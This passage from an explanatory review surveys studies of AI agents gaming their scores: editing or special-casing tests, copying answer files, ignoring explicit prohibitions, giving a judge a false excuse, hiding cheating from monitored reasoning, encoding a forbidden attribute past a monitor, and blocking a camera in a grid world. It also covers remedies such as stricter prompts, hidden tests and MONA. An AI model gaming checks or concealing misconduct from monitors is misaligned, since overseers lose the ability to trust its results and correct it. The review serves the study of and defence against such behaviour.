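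The two studies also seem to disagree about difficulty. Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had more on harder versions, while Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that were originally easy. The study designs may explain this. Thaman's tasks had honest solutions, so extra difficulty may have made shortcuts more attractive, whereas the tasks Zhong and colleagues used had none, so extra difficulty may only have made it harder to find a way to cheat.

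Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Zhong and colleagues generally found more cheating among stronger models, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, in which more capable models exploited the scoring less. Rogero also describes cases outside the laboratory, from ordinary coding sessions to attacks on other organisations' computers.

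All such comparisons depend on detecting cheating. A benchmark from August 2026 calls current detection methods underdeveloped, since they often rely on a language model to inspect an agent's reasoning afterwards (*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026)). This can be unreliable. On the impossible tasks, models acting as judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case the judge accepted an agent's claim that it had broken the instructions so that the software would stay compatible with older versions.

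### Telling the agent what the score omits

The simplest remedy is to state the missing requirement. Zhong and colleagues compared increasingly strict instructions. The loosest asked for a program that followed the specification and passed all the tests. The strictest told the agent to stop if a test was faulty and not to shape its program to pass. They also tried letting agents end the task and ask for human help.

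| Change | Benchmark (conflicting tests) | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for help | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
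| Option to ask for help | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

On LiveCodeBench, the stricter wording made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original tasks. It helped much less on SWE-bench. There, the option to ask for help worked better for OpenAI's models, with a fairly small loss of performance on ordinary tasks, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. This option gives the agent an honest choice that does not lead to failure, which it previously lacked.

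Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues independently developed a similar coding test and found a similar pattern. Letting models decline an impossible task greatly reduced exploitation by models from OpenAI and xAI, but had no effect or slightly raised it for the others. In the task with the empty file, telling models to skip anything they couldn't do brought the rate below 3% for every model except Grok, where it was 7%.

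They also told models not to use the particular exploit available in each setting. This reduced exploitation in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales setting but changed little in the coding settings. They point out that a developer won't know every exploit in advance and so can't write such specific instructions, which is the same difficulty the warehouse manager had with the horns.

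An instruction can also fail when it names the exact exploit. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication on LessWrong, gave OpenAI's o3 a script that trains a model and asked it to make the script faster without changing the result. The agent could save time by copying the finished model instead of training one. It exploited the task in all ten runs, and kept doing so after the author added a sentence forbidding the copy. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the exploitation to three runs in ten.

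The warning may have worked because it gave the exploit a downside, or because it suited a model that seemed to treat the task as a competition. Ten runs and one language-model judge are too little evidence to tell which. When the author removed the warning and presented the task as a colleague's request, the exploitation returned.

### Improving the tests

A developer can also make the score harder to exploit. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on SWE-bench fell almost to zero, but agents solved fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored the lost performance. Read-only access worked best against models that cheated by editing tests, but it did not prevent other ways of cheating.

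Thaman reports that simple changes to the environment cut the rate of exploitation by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing task success. This implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. In one task, o3 had to search a large service log for certain records but found a file containing the answers and copied them. After Thaman removed access to the file, o3 did the search and solved the task.

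The difference is understandable because an honest agent has no use for an answer file, while tests are useful both for checking a program and for cheating. A developer can keep some tests visible and score the work on others, as Thaman's benchmark does by recalculating the results on hidden data. Hidden tests still have to cover what the principal cares about. More tests of the delivery counter won't show that it exposes customers' addresses unless some of them check privacy.

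Closing one loophole may also lead an agent to another. Rogero describes agents that looked for other ways to get an answer after developers blocked the obvious one, and concludes that preventing every form of cheating is usually not feasible.

Developers could instead penalise cheating that a monitor detects during training. Rogero cites research in which models trained this way kept exploiting the score but hid this from their written reasoning. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean less cheating or better concealment. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misconduct partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misconduct. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection.

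### Rewarding approved steps instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose changing how far ahead training looks. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to a high total reward, including rewards at later steps. MONA trains each step only on

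immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. The training no longer takes those later effects into account.

One MONA experiment shows why this can work. A model first writes tests for a programming problem, then writes a program that has to pass them. Another model, the overseer, scores whether the tests are correct but not whether they cover the problem properly. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 0.9, and the program then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. The totals are 1.5 and 1.9, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step only on the 0.9, which gives neither kind of test an advantage, even if the overseer doesn't notice that some are trivial.

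This also means MONA doesn't teach the model to write thorough tests. The model keeps whatever tendency it had before to test thoroughly or not, and changing that would take a better overseer that rewards test coverage.

The experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ten training runs per method. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. This earned higher measured rewards than MONA, but MONA's programs did better on high-quality tests that the model never saw.

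A second experiment concerned loan decisions. The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor failed to catch. Changing only the stated nationality greatly reduced its score. With MONA, the change had no effect, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality. Avoiding the forbidden use of nationality therefore lowered the measured reward, because nationality was the best predictor in this artificial data.

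In the third experiment, an agent in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so an agent that blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes gets more reward unless this takes at least 100 extra steps. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera, but one trained with MONA did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, an agent trained with some intermediate horizon performed well without blocking the camera.

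The protection works only if outcomes don't influence the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make from the summary. The model again learned to hint at nationality, because the hints improved the copy's decisions.

MONA also can't prevent an exploit that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a program that returned the expected answer to each test. Many of the exploits on impossible tasks work this way, so MONA might do little to prevent them unless an overseer can recognise them. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately.

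An agent trained with MONA also won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo won a game with the help of a move that experts first took for a mistake, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems and advise better monitoring first. They intend MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate from the results.
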